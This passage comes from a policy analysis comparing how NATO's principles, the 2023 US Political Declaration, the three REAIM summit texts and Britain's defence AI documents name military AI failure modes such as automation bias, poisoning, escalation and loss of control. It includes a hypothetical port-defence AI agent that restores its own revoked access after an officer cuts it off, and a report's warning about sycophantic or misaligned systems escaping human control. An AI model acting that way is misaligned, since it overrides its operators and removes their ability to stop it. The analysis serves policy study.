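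Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form, and that the shared system apply the strictest one and log it. This would protect cautious members, but it might also stop another Ally from using the system against an incoming salvo when that Ally's own rules would allow it to fire. Oktenli concedes that the problem is not yet a crisis, but the case is still a useful test of the principles because the problem could arise even if every machine worked perfectly.

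### From principles to tests

NATO made its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which ministers approved in October 2022, responsible for putting the principles into practice. The board's main product was to be a certification standard. The board began work on the standard in February 2023, and NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of that year as the deadline. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology*, updated on 30 November 2026, records the start of the work but no completion.

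The planned standard would also have been limited, because NATO specified a "process standard", which normally governs the steps a team follows and does not set a maximum error rate for the finished system. Project owners at NATO assess their own adherence to the principles, although they have an interest in a favourable result. National governments can use the board's tools or ignore them. The board must also avoid "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance". None of these provisions specifies which failures a reviewer should test for.

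A more detailed tool exists. In 2024 the head of the Pentagon's responsible AI team said the team had worked with NATO to develop a version of its toolkit matched to NATO's principles. The toolkit is an interactive checklist for people who build or buy AI. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies*, the NATO version is not public, so outsiders cannot see which failures it covers.

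Since then, NATO's public initiatives have mostly aimed to speed up adoption. Its Rapid Adoption Action Plan of June 2025 aims to bring new technology into Allied forces within 24 months and encourages governments to "accept risk". The plan does include NATO standards of approval for new products, and in March 2026 a NATO test range in Latvia began its first campaign to test and validate uncrewed systems. NATO's account of the campaign does not list failures or pass marks. No public NATO text of 2025 or 2026 appears to turn the six principles into tests that a system could fail.

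That leaves more to the Allies, whose positions may be diverging. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, argues that the United States has abandoned many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy. European governments had assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from America would continue to comply with the shared principles. Without a common test, each buyer has to check compliance itself.

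NATO's researchers have gone further than its policymakers on loss of control. The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, published by a research group in December 2025, distinguishes real-time control from control exercised beforehand, and control by one person from control shared among several. GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* counts 17 methods in the report for keeping control, including design practices, measures of situational awareness and training. The group treats control as depending on people, machines and organisations together, which must maintain it throughout a system's life. The governability principle mainly offers an off switch, which would be only one part of such control.

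Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI* reports that the group found no universal solution and no agreement on what "meaningful human control" requires in practice. Oktenli notes that the United States rejects the phrase, which may help explain why it appears in NATO's research but not in its principles. The NATO Science and Technology Organization's summary of a related symposium on information warfare more bluntly identified speed as the cause of the problem, raising the danger of human factors becoming "the first victim of speed (again)". This describes a loss of control in which operators cannot keep up. Research papers do not commit the Allies to anything, so these findings do not change the grades above.

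## The US Political Declaration of 2023

NATO's principles commit only its members, but the United States offered much of the same vocabulary to every other government in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The State Department presented a draft in February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague, and released the final text that November after negotiating the wording with other governments. The two-page final text has a preamble, ten measures lettered A to J, six commitments about carrying them out, and a short note defining "artificial intelligence" and "autonomy".

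Steene and Jenks (2023) go through the Declaration paragraph by paragraph in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a commentary that appeared the same month. It is the best guide to what the drafters meant. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the Declaration, but Chris Jenks, a law-of-war adviser to the US Army, did not. Their stated goal is to promote the Declaration, so they don't look for gaps in it, and their explanations don't count towards the grades.

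The Declaration defines "military AI capabilities" to include weapons as well as systems for decision support, intelligence, payroll, recruitment and promotion. It therefore applies when an officer at headquarters accepts a program's mistaken target suggestion, a case that Directive 3000.09 does not cover.

### What the ten measures cover

Five of the measures set up general oversight without naming a particular failure. Under measure A, armed forces adopt the principles. Under B, states take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of AI lawful, and consider how AI could help protect civilians. C has senior officials oversee "high-consequence applications", E requires "appropriate care" from personnel, and F requires methods, data and documentation that a state's own defence staff can audit. Steene and Jenks give the Pentagon's senior reviews of autonomous weapons as an example of C.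 They add that F is not meant to let anyone outside a defence ministry conduct audits.

The Declaration mentions unintended bias twice, in measure D and in the preamble, which calls on states to "minimize unintended bias and accidents". An accident can have almost any cause, so the word "accidents" is no more specific about the failure than "unintended behaviour" would be.

Steene and Jenks explain bias mostly through personnel decisions. They argue that the word "unintended" is necessary because a program that screens soldiers for promotion might deliberately favour air-defence officers or people with language skills. The unintended biases they list concern race, colour, national origin, religion, sex and gender, though they leave the list open. The Defense Innovation Board's example of wanted bias, by contrast, came from combat. Measure D would also cover a sonar classifier that mistakes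 one country's fishing boats for minelayers because its training recordings contained few such boats, but a ministry that relied on the commentary would probably check its promotion software first.

Measure G names automation bias, which the 2020 American principles and NATO's principles do not. It calls on states to train the people who use AI, or approve its use, to understand a system's limitations, make "context-informed judgments" and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Steene and Jenks describe the bias as over-trust, in which people "reflexively or thoughtlessly concur" with a machine's recommendation. This description fits an officer who neglected to check a suggestion better than one who had only 15 seconds to do so, and training wouldn't give the second officer more time. Measure G sets no limits on workload or pace. The Declaration also cites no evidence on whether training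 is enough, which experiments on automation bias can test.

One American official was reluctant to apply the term "automation bias" to a real case. In Arms Control Today's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024), the interviewers asked Assistant Secretary of State Mallory Stewart about reports that Israel, which had not endorsed the Declaration, was using a system called Lavender to identify targets in Gaza without careful human review. Stewart agreed that countries should take steps to prevent automation bias, but would not discuss the reports.

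Measure I covers testing and includes a failure that does not fit neatly into any of the eight categories. If a system keeps learning after it enters service, states should ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". For example, a supply robot that learns from its own deliveries might gradually shorten the distance at which it stops for people, because stopping slows it down. Tests before fielding would not have caught this fault, because it did not exist yet. The measure suggests monitoring as one way to find such changes.

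Measure J names "unintended behavior" and implies loss of control. It says states should have safeguards against failures, such as ways to catch unintended consequences before they happen or to respond when a system misbehaves, "for example by disengaging or deactivating" it. Like the 2020 "Governable" principle, it does not specify what causes the behavior. Steene and Jenks illustrate the measure with space-launch rockets, on which AI-enabled monitoring can trigger self-destruction faster than a person could. In this example the off switch is itself automated, and the danger is that a rocket strays too quickly for its controllers to stop it, not that it resists them.

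### Well-defined uses and wrong objectives

Measure H is the part of the declaration most likely to cover goal misspecification. It requires military AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and designs that "fulfill those intended functions". According to Steene and Jenks, a vaguer use makes unintended outcomes more likely. This nearly describes goal misspecification, since designers given a vague request have to choose an objective themselves and may choose badly.

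But a use can be explicit while the objective is wrong. Suppose an army wants software to schedule helicopter flights for wounded soldiers, and its designers score the software on the average time from request to hospital. With one helicopter, flying the shortest trips first gives the lowest average. A soldier with a broken wrist five minutes away would go before one bleeding heavily forty minutes away. The software would be doing the job the army bought it for, and tests "within [its] well-defined uses" would show excellent results if the testers used the same score. A fuller description of the use, such as "evacuate the wounded in order of medical urgency", would have prevented the mistake. Measure H makes such a description more likely, but doesn't require anyone to check that the score matches it.

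State Department officials explained the measure differently. Stewart described a military that designs AI for one use and then switches it to another setting "without changing anything about the AI". Paul Dean, Stewart's deputy, said in the department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024) that the United States did not want countries to buy AI applications and use them for tasks they were not designed for. Both officials described brittleness and off-label use, but neither mentioned a system that does its intended job according to the wrong metric.

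Goal misspecification is graded absent here, as it is for the 2020 principles, which use nearly the same words about well-defined uses and intended functions. A generous reader could make a better case for counting it as named from measure I, because the supply robot's stopping distance shrinks as a result of an objective that rewards speed. Monitoring would catch that change if someone had listed stopping distance as a critical safety feature, but it would not catch the helicopter schedule, which degrades no safety feature.

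### Opponents and escalation

The Declaration does not mention spoofing, poisoned data, jamming or decoys. Measure I lists "security" among the qualities that states should test, which is barely enough for an "implied" under the standard applied to the 2020 principles. Steene and Jenks, in their comment on measure I, discuss matching the rigour of testing to the consequences of failure and do not mention enemies. The omission is surprising because the Pentagon had reissued Directive 3000.09, which lists spoofing, decoys and cyber attacks, only three weeks before the State Department presented the draft. The drafters plainly had access to a fuller list. They may have wanted a text short and general enough for many governments to accept, but neither the text nor official commentary gives a reason.

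The final text also omits escalation. The fact sheet that the US government released with the Declaration mentions it, but as something AI could prevent. According to the fact sheet, as quoted by Steene and Jenks, AI will give decision-makers "higher-quality information" faster, which "could help avoid unintended escalation". This could well happen, since a commander who learns within a minute that an approaching aircraft is an airliner is less likely to shoot it down.

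However, the benefit depends on the information being right and on somebody checking for errors. In May 2023, Stewart warned the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that information from AI can be inaccurate, lack context or be "completely made up", according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law. If a commander quickly receives a fabricated report of a missile launch and accepts it out of automation bias, the speed makes things worse. The Declaration names automation bias in measure G but nowhere connects it with a crisis.

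### What changed between February and November

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* printed all twelve measures in the draft, so they can be compared with the final text. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, concluded that the changes were either improvements or very minor, apart from the loss of a clause on nuclear weapons. The clear improvements include the addition of automation bias and a new requirement that methods be transparent to defence personnel as well as auditable.

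Other changes weakened the text more than Depp's assessment suggests. The draft required states to design AI that can be disengaged or deactivated when it misbehaves. The final text lists deactivation only as an example of an "appropriate" safeguard, so a state could meet measure J with a system that nobody can switch off, if the system had other protections. The final text also drops "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the clause on appropriate care and mentions judgment only in measure G, as something that training should make possible.

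The third change concerns exports. Under the draft, states' continuing discussions were to include how to apply the practices when they export military AI. The final text drops this, although a system sold to a country with a different climate, enemies and vehicles could easily fail in the way Dean and Stewart described. Depp writes that the drafters abandoned the pledge to continue discussions, but they moved it to the list of commitments at the end.

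The most important deletion was the nuclear clause, which asked states to maintain human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing ..." on using nuclear weapons. Because it included "informing", the clause would have covered software that interprets early-warning data, as well as any system that could transmit a launch order. The clause was a safeguard against AI starting or enlarging a nuclear war, so the draft implied that escalation was a failure mode, which nothing in the final text does.

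There are two accounts of why the clause was deleted. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, attribute the deletion to American consultations with allies, which suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion", citing remarks that Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins made when the United States launched the final text. Depp writes that the many signatories without nuclear weapons feared that agreeing to constrain such weapons would make them appear to accept the weapons as legitimate. Steene and Jenks do not mention the deletion.

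The two accounts are compatible, since allies may have raised this objection in the consultations. On either account, the United States still worried about the danger. It had made the same commitment with Britain and France in 2022, in a working paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Dean repeated in 2024 that the United States would never leave a decision on nuclear use to AI, and wanted China and Russia to make the same promise. Depp thought the five permanent members of the UN Security Council were a better forum for the clause, because they have nuclear weapons. The clause returned in 2024 in the text of the second REAIM summit.

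The grades for the two versions are as follows.

| Failure mode | February draft | Final text | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Implied | Named | "context-informed judgments" in the draft; "automation bias" in the final text |
| Unintended bias | Named | Named | "unintended bias" |
| Adversarial manipulation | Implied | Implied | "security" as an object of testing |
| Brittleness | Implied | Implied | "explicit, well-defined uses", with testing inside them |
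| Unintended behaviour | Named | Named | "unintended behavior" |
| Loss of control | Implied | Implied | "disengage or deactivate" in the draft; "disengaging or deactivating" in the final text |
| Goal misspecification | Absent | Absent | none |
| Escalation | Implied | Absent | "human control and involvement" in nuclear decisions |

Both versions also name the loss of safety features in self-learning systems.

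### Borrowed wording

Much of the Declaration comes from earlier American texts, several of which NATO had already adapted. The American Journal of International Law article describes it as "internationalizing" the Pentagon's and NATO's documents, and individual phrases in the Declaration support that description.

| Declaration | American antecedent | NATO's principles of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| "proactive steps to minimize unintended bias" | "deliberate steps" in the 2020 principles | "proactive steps" |
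| "explicit, well-defined uses" | The same words in the 2020 principles | Well-defined use cases |
| Testing of "safety, security, and effectiveness" | The same qualities in the 2020 principles | "safety, security, and robustness" |
| "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" | "disengage or deactivate" in the 2020 principles | "disengagement or deactivation" |
| Safety features "have not been degraded" | Retesting rule in Directive 3000.09 | None |
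| Training on limitations | Operator training in Directive 3000.09 | None |
| "automation bias" | None | None |

The February draft called for "deliberate" steps against bias, as the Pentagon's principles did, but measure D of the final text calls for "proactive" ones. Depp reads this as a new emphasis on fixing bias before it causes harm. A simpler explanation may be that "proactive" is NATO's word and more than half of the endorsing states were European. Steene and Jenks trace measure D to the Pentagon's principle and note its similarity to NATO's.

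The Declaration's origin in the Pentagon's 2020 principles limits how much its omissions can reveal. Those principles did not mention goal misspecification, and diplomats did not add it when they adapted them. The governments that later endorsed the Declaration accepted a list of dangers that the Pentagon had largely written three years earlier for its own use, rather than each arriving at the same list independently. The addition of automation bias is the clearest evidence that somebody reconsidered the list during 2023, though it is not public who asked for it.

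### Endorsements and the end of the process

The United States had announced no other endorsing states by October 2023. Critics condemned the draft. An official of the campaign Stop Killer Robots called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years", because the campaign wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons and saw voluntary guidelines as a way to avoid one. Stewart later said that the guidelines were consistent with pursuing a treaty and that a binding agreement might eventually follow.

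On 1 November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the final text of the declaration. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) gives a total of 47 later that month, and Su and colleagues count 58 by November 2024. The list included Britain, Japan, Australia, Singapore and Libya. China, India and Pakistan were not on the list in 2024.

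The endorsing states began to work on the details. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that 161 participants from 60 countries met in Washington in March 2024 and planned three working groups. The United States and Bahrain led one on assurance, meaning technical measures that justify confidence in a system's reliability. Canada and Portugal led one on accountability, and Austria chaired the third. The two-page declaration doesn't list failures for testers to look for, and the assurance group could have supplied that list.

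The process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, which mentions no formal American withdrawal from the text. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) describes a wider American shift from multilateral leadership to a more isolationist position. Washington has still addressed human involvement. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, as Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But this bilateral understanding gives the declaration's other endorsing states no forum for comparing tests or training.

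In February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn suggested in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the REAIM summits, led by middle powers from the start, could take over some of the Declaration's work helping countries build the capacity to use military AI responsibly.

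## The three REAIM summit texts, 2023 to 2026

The REAIM summits began in February 2023, when the Netherlands and South Korea brought governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups to The Hague. Seoul hosted the second summit in September 2024, and the Spanish city of A Coruña hosted the third in February 2026. Each ended with a short, non-binding text that states could endorse: the Call to Action, the Blueprint for Action and the Pathways to Action. Because all three came out of one process, comparing them shows how its list of dangers changed over three years.

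### The Call to Action, 2023

In the 2023 REAIM Call to Action, endorsing states make the unusual admission that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend and anticipate" what will follow from bringing AI into their armed forces. The preamble lists worldwide concerns about unreliable systems, the human role, unclear liability, unintended consequences and "unintended escalation". The final US Declaration left out escalation nine months later. The Call to Action includes it but does not explain how AI would cause it.

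Two paragraphs concern the people who use AI. One calls for human oversight that allows for "constraints in time and capacities", which covers an officer who has only seconds to check a suggestion. The other calls for personnel to understand the limitations of AI systems, such as biased data, and for research and training on how users rely on AI "to avoid an undesirable effect". That effect is presumably too much trust, so the text implies automation bias without naming it, though the phrase would also fit an operator who ignores a correct warning.

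The Call to Action also warns that states adopting AI too late may suffer "a military disadvantage", and that states adopting it too early, without enough research and testing, may cause "inadvertent harm". Only the second warning covers failures of the technology, and the text does not specify which failures testing should catch. It also never mentions opponents who might deceive or corrupt an AI system.

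### The Blueprint for Action, 2024

The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) sorts risks by source: design flaws, unintended consequences (including those from "data, algorithmic and other biases"), misuse or malicious use, and the way AI interacts with conflicts and with regional and global stability. It then lists four strategic dangers: an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold of conflict.

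The phrase "design flaws" is the closest any of the three texts comes to goal misspecification, but it is too general to count as naming or implying a wrong objective. A mine-clearing robot scored on square metres cleared per hour may keep putting off overgrown ground, where the work is slow, even if most of the mines are there. That is a design flaw, but so is a battery that fails in the cold, and a tester told to look for design flaws would probably find the battery first.

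Only some of the strategic dangers count as failure modes. An arms race can happen without a malfunction, and so can a lower threshold of conflict, since a government might send drones on a raid for which it would not have risked pilots. Escalation counts as a named failure mode because the text links it to what AI applications do in a conflict.

The clause on nuclear weapons got the most attention, and AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) led with it. The clause repeats the commitment to human control over informing and executing nuclear decisions that the United States had put in its draft Declaration and then deleted. The Blueprint adds that the clause is "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". According to Depp, states without nuclear weapons feared legitimising them, and the addition may well have made the old wording acceptable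 by addressing that fear.

The Blueprint is weaker than the Call to Action on human users. It drops the references to time pressure and to reliance on AI, and calls for personnel to be able to "understand, explain, trace and trust" what a system produces. Operators should trust an output once they understand it, but the text treats trust only as something to build and never warns against too much of it.

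In the Blueprint for Action, states commit only to further discussion of remedies such as rigorous testing, continuous monitoring and better cyber security. *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, called the Blueprint a step forward but criticised it for offering no guidance on implementation and no resources. The Blueprint identifies applications that deserve particular attention, including decision-support systems for combat, cyber operations and electronic warfare, but does not describe how AI might fail in any of them.

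### The Pathways to Action, 2026

The drafters of the third text could draw on much more material, because the Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM) had reported five months earlier. The Dutch government launched this expert commission at the first summit, and its members include the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) argues that armed forces should build legal and ethical compliance into AI from the earliest stage of development, and describes in some detail how machine-learning systems and their users go wrong.

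The Pathways to Action takes note of that report and recommends practical measures to governments. It also names several dangers that the two earlier texts did not.

The opening paragraph lists "miscalculation, bias, loss of control or escalation" as risks that states need to understand better. The list no longer includes the arms race or the lower threshold of conflict, so more of it concerns what AI systems and their users do.

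States should also consider "unanticipated, emergent behaviours" when they assess risks before deployment. GC REAIM describes emergent outputs as ones that nobody programmed or anticipated. For example, engineers might program each drone in a swarm to keep its distance from the others and fly towards the strongest radio signal. Each rule is sensible, but together they could leave the whole swarm circling a television mast. The idea is new to the REAIM texts, but the Pentagon's 2023 weapons directive already required tests for emergent behaviour.

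The Pathways text finally mentions opponents as well. It warns of "adversarial manipulation of data, models and outputs", and a separate paragraph calls for protection against data poisoning, including by terrorist groups. The protections it lists concern the integrity, availability and confidentiality of data. They would help against an intruder who alters a training set, but not against an enemy who uses decoys, such as inflatable tanks, without tampering with the data.

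The most unusual entry concerns testing. States should anticipate rapid advances in capability that "may outpace assurance methods", up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which would surpass them. When capability outpaces assurance, a system enters service before anyone knows how to test it properly, which makes every other failure harder to find but is not a failure mode in itself.

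The text asks states to anticipate that danger but does little else about it. It supports research on robustness and on interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model. It also recommends that states link each system to "defined use cases" for which they have tested it. That works for a mine detector but is much harder for a general-purpose agent, whose appeal is that officers can give it tasks nobody listed in advance. The text doesn't recommend delaying a system that the available tests can't adequately assess.

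Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) reports that the opening panel in A Coruña recommended shortening military procurement to keep up with AI. The article objects that procurement is slow partly because it gives engineers time to check that a system is fit for service. The summit's final text is partly in line with this objection, since it recommends building testing requirements into procurement.

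The 2026 text does not use the term "automation bias", although the US Declaration had used it in 2023 and GC REAIM defines it. But it deals with the problem better than the Blueprint did. It recommends that decision-support systems "support, not replace" human judgement, and that states consider training and fatigue when deciding how to involve people. It also recommends that staff have a familiarisation phase before using a system in operations, and that industry address user-interface problems early. These measures go beyond the Declaration's reliance on training, which matters because a well-trained officer at the end of a night shift may still approve whatever appears on the screen. The missing term matters mainly to testers, who have no defined error to measure.

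The grades for the three texts are as follows.

| Failure mode | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Implied | Implied | Implied | "reliance on the AI systems" in 2023; "human judgement" in 2024 and 2026 |
| Unintended bias | Named | Named | Named | "biases" in 2023 and 2024; "unintended biases" in 2026 |
| Adversarial manipulation | Absent | Implied | Named | "enhanced cyber security" in 2024; "poisoning" in 2026 |
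| Brittleness | Absent | Absent | Implied | "defined use cases" in 2026 |
| Unintended behaviour | Named | Named | Named | "unintended consequences" in 2023 and 2024; "emergent behaviours" in 2026 |
| Loss of control | Implied | Implied | Named | "human oversight" in 2023; "human judgement and control" in 2024; "loss of control" in 2026 |
| Goal misspecification | Absent | Absent | Absent | none |
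| Escalation | Named | Named | Named | "escalation" |

Two of these grades are doubtful. The 2024 grade for adversarial manipulation rests on a measure that governments promised only to discuss. A generous reader could raise the 2023 grade for brittleness to implied, because the Call to Action recognises a need to assess risks in "different military contexts".

### What "loss of control" means

The Pathways text uses "loss of control" once and does not define it. The term is listed with miscalculation and escalation, which suggests that it refers to leaders losing control of a crisis. It could also mean that operators cannot intervene in time, or that a system pursues its own aims. The text's later reference to AGI and superintelligence makes this last reading more plausible here than in NATO's or the Pentagon's principles. The drafters may have left the term undefined so that delegations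 with different concerns could all accept it.

We can narrow it down by asking which recommendations would help in each case. Suppose a navy uses an AI agent to defend a port's computer network, and the agent starts disconnecting fuel pumps that it wrongly takes for infected machines. The duty officer is exhausted, and the alerts scroll past too quickly to read. Several recommendations address this situation. A navy that took fatigue into account might have put a second person on the shift, better interface design might have put the pumps at the top of the screen, and a clear chain of command would tell the officer whether to overrule the agent or wake someone senior. If a neighbouring state then mistook the silent port for a sign of mobilisation, the crisis-communication arrangements suggested in the text could help reduce tensions.

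Suppose the officer revokes the agent's access, but the agent has learned to treat any interruption as an attack and restores it. Being rested and having an excellent screen would not help the officer. The text recommends assessing emergent behaviours, which might have exposed the problem before deployment, and interpretability research, which might eventually make it easier to see. It also recommends audit trails and digital forensics, which would help investigators later work out what happened. But no recommendation gives the officer a way to stop the agent.

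The 2026 text names loss of control as a danger but has no provision for shutting a system down. The Pentagon's 2020 principles, NATO's principles and the US Declaration all mention deactivating a system that misbehaves, though they don't name loss of control as the reason. GC REAIM had recommended "termination obligations" and cited a civilian guideline under which a system should be shut down promptly once people can no longer control it. An off switch might not be enough to stop an agent that restores its own access, but requiring one would give testers a reason to find out whether it works.

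The recommendations mostly fit a loss of control in which people are too tired, too slow or too confused about their authority to intervene. The reference to superintelligence suggests that at least some drafters had the other kind in mind, but little in the text would help with it.

### What became of the commission's advice

RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) finds that the Pathways text adopts only two of the commission's five core recommendations: to base military AI on law and ethics, and to write national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life. The text omits the other three, which call for a legally binding commitment to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a permanent international dialogue, and a central network of experts.

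Just Security judges the text more favourably, finding that it echoes many of the commission's recommendations and is more prescriptive than the Blueprint. HCSS (2026), the Dutch think tank that serves as the commission's secretariat, cites the text's reference to the commission's report as evidence that the commission contributed directly to policy. HCSS has an interest in that conclusion, and the reference alone does not show that the text follows the report.

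The two sides are partly counting different things. The commission's report also contains dozens of practical recommendations, several of which reached the final text, including audit trails, incident reporting and regular risk assessment. RSIS's count is a little harsh on the expert network, because the text recommends knowledge-sharing hubs, regional centres of excellence and directories of contact points, which could serve some of the same functions.

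Of the three missing core recommendations, only the nuclear one concerns a failure mode. The Blueprint had included a nuclear clause 17 months earlier. RSIS finds the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals, and notes that all of them voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. This may be right, but it does not explain why the United States endorsed the Blueprint with that clause. China did not endorse the Blueprint, but two months later its president agreed with the American president that humans should make decisions on nuclear use. RSIS infers its explanation from interests and votes and does not cite an account by the drafters.

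GC REAIM's version would have restored only part of the Blueprint's clause. It called for human control over the decision to "authorize" nuclear use, whereas the Blueprint also covered actions that inform the decision. The recommendation is also less firm than its title suggests, because it calls for agreement "at a legally binding level" but accepts national policy declarations as one way to achieve it.

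For failure modes, the bigger loss is the commission's technical and psychological detail. GC REAIM lists six common limitations of machine-learning systems, including brittleness, made-up answers and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). It attributes made-up answers and sycophancy partly to the models' training objectives. This comes close to describing goal misspecification, because a model rewarded for pleasing people may learn to tell a commander that a bad plan is sound. The report also warns of highly capable systems that are "insufficiently 'aligned'" with the values of the people they serve. It discusses machines that escape human control too, although it calls such scenarios speculative.

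Besides automation bias, the report describes two user failures that the Pathways text does not mention. In anchoring, an early AI estimate of civilian casualties distorts later judgements even after new data contradict it. In deskilling, commanders who rely on AI gradually lose the ability to weigh civilian harm against military advantage without it.

The host governments knew about these points. The Spanish foreign and defence ministries commented on the commission's work before publication, as did ministries from the Netherlands, South Korea, Britain, Singapore and Kenya. In their foreword, the Dutch foreign and defence ministers mentioned one form of brittleness, training data that do not match "the situation on the ground". A clause on over-reliance or badly chosen objectives would have been shorter than the paragraph on appointing a Chief Responsible AI Officer, though a 28-paragraph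 text that dozens of governments have to accept cannot include everything in a long report.

### Who endorsed the texts

Support grew slightly in 2024 and then fell sharply.

| Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, 2026 | 35 at the summit, 40 three weeks later | No | No |

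Counts of participating states vary because states can join late. For the first text, Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* gives 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. GC REAIM gives 58 for the first text and 63 for the second. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had reached 45 names by July 2026. It includes three nuclear-armed states (Britain, France and Pakistan) but not Russia, India or Israel.

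Reuters reported that 85 countries attended the third summit. In its report, published by Dawn as *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), delegates said tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments wary of signing joint agreements. Horowitz, who sat on the commission, and Kahn make a similar argument and add that the American and Chinese delegations were much smaller than in Seoul. RSIS also blames the summit's delay from 2025, saying the process lost some momentum as a result.

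A different explanation is that the text itself put states off. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Just Security also links the missing endorsements to the more detailed measures. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear accepting limits that their adversaries do not accept.

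This second explanation matters more for a study of failure modes, because it would mean that more specific texts win fewer endorsements. The evidence for it is thin. Most of the measures are optional, using verbs such as "consider" and "encourage", and Just Security notes that states have given no official reasons for endorsing or staying out. The fall in support also coincided with a broader American retreat from such agreements, which would probably have reduced support for a vaguer text too.

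The third summit, in A Coruña, ended without a host for a fourth. RSIS suggests that any future meeting may need to move away from outcome documents and focus on putting guardrails into practice.

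## National defence strategies of Britain, France, Canada, India and Japan

A defence ministry writing for its own staff can name whatever dangers it likes, because it doesn't have to satisfy dozens of delegations as the drafters of a summit text do. Britain has published three such documents since 2022: a strategy for senior leaders, a shorter policy statement on safety and ethics, and a directive for the people who build, buy and test AI. Comparing them shows whether the directive names more failures than the strategy.

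Britain is the only country graded here. France's 2019 task force report, Canada's defence AI strategy, India's framework for trustworthy AI and Japan's ministry guidelines were not available for the same close reading. The British results are therefore not evidence of what those four governments name or omit.

### Three texts for three kinds of reader

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (June 2022) is mainly meant to speed up the adoption of AI, and the ministry wants every senior leader in defence to read it. It tells the department to become "prepared to tolerate increased risk" and to deliver some algorithms within hours.

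The UK Ministry of Defence published a policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), alongside its defence AI strategy. The statement sets out five ethical principles, which the ministry developed over 18 months with more than 100 experts. They cover every use of AI "from battlespace to back office", and the ministry describes them as closely aligned with NATO's.

The directive is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936 (Joint Service Publication 936). It turns the five principles into more than 200 numbered paragraphs, in which "must" marks a compulsory step and "should" marks good practice. All ministry staff must apply it, from researchers to the people who use the system. A later ministry report calls it the "principal policy framework" for adopting AI safely and responsibly.

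JSP 936 is less strict than this suggests. Its cover note describes it as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. The directive's second part, an ethical risk assessment toolkit, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a tool made with the ministry's science laboratory. It may cover failures that the first part omits.

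### The strategy

Much of the UK strategy's discussion of danger concerns other people's use of AI, for example in disinformation, faster cyber attacks and explosive drone boats. In one passage on attacks against British systems, the Ministry of Defence expects adversaries to try "'poisoning' our data", corrupting hardware in the supply chain and interfering with communications and commands. It plans to harden its systems and to develop "reversionary modes", or ways to keep operating when the AI cannot be trusted.

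The strategy also acknowledges that AI can fail without enemy action. AI-enabled forces may "display unexpected behaviours", sometimes because several systems interact in unforeseen ways. Some capabilities "will simply malfunction", especially if armed forces compromise safety standards in the rush to field them, yet the strategy itself repeatedly urges speed. It proposes a new testing and certification framework that would keep risk "as low as reasonably practical" and continue testing after a system enters service.

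The strategy gives escalation more attention than any of the American or NATO texts do. It warns that more autonomous platforms and less human involvement could "create spirals of violence and escalation", and adds that knowing whether a system was AI-enabled may be crucial in a crisis. If a drone boat rams a foreign patrol vessel, for example, that vessel's navy will want to know whether an officer ordered the collision or the software failed, and it may have only minutes to decide how to respond.

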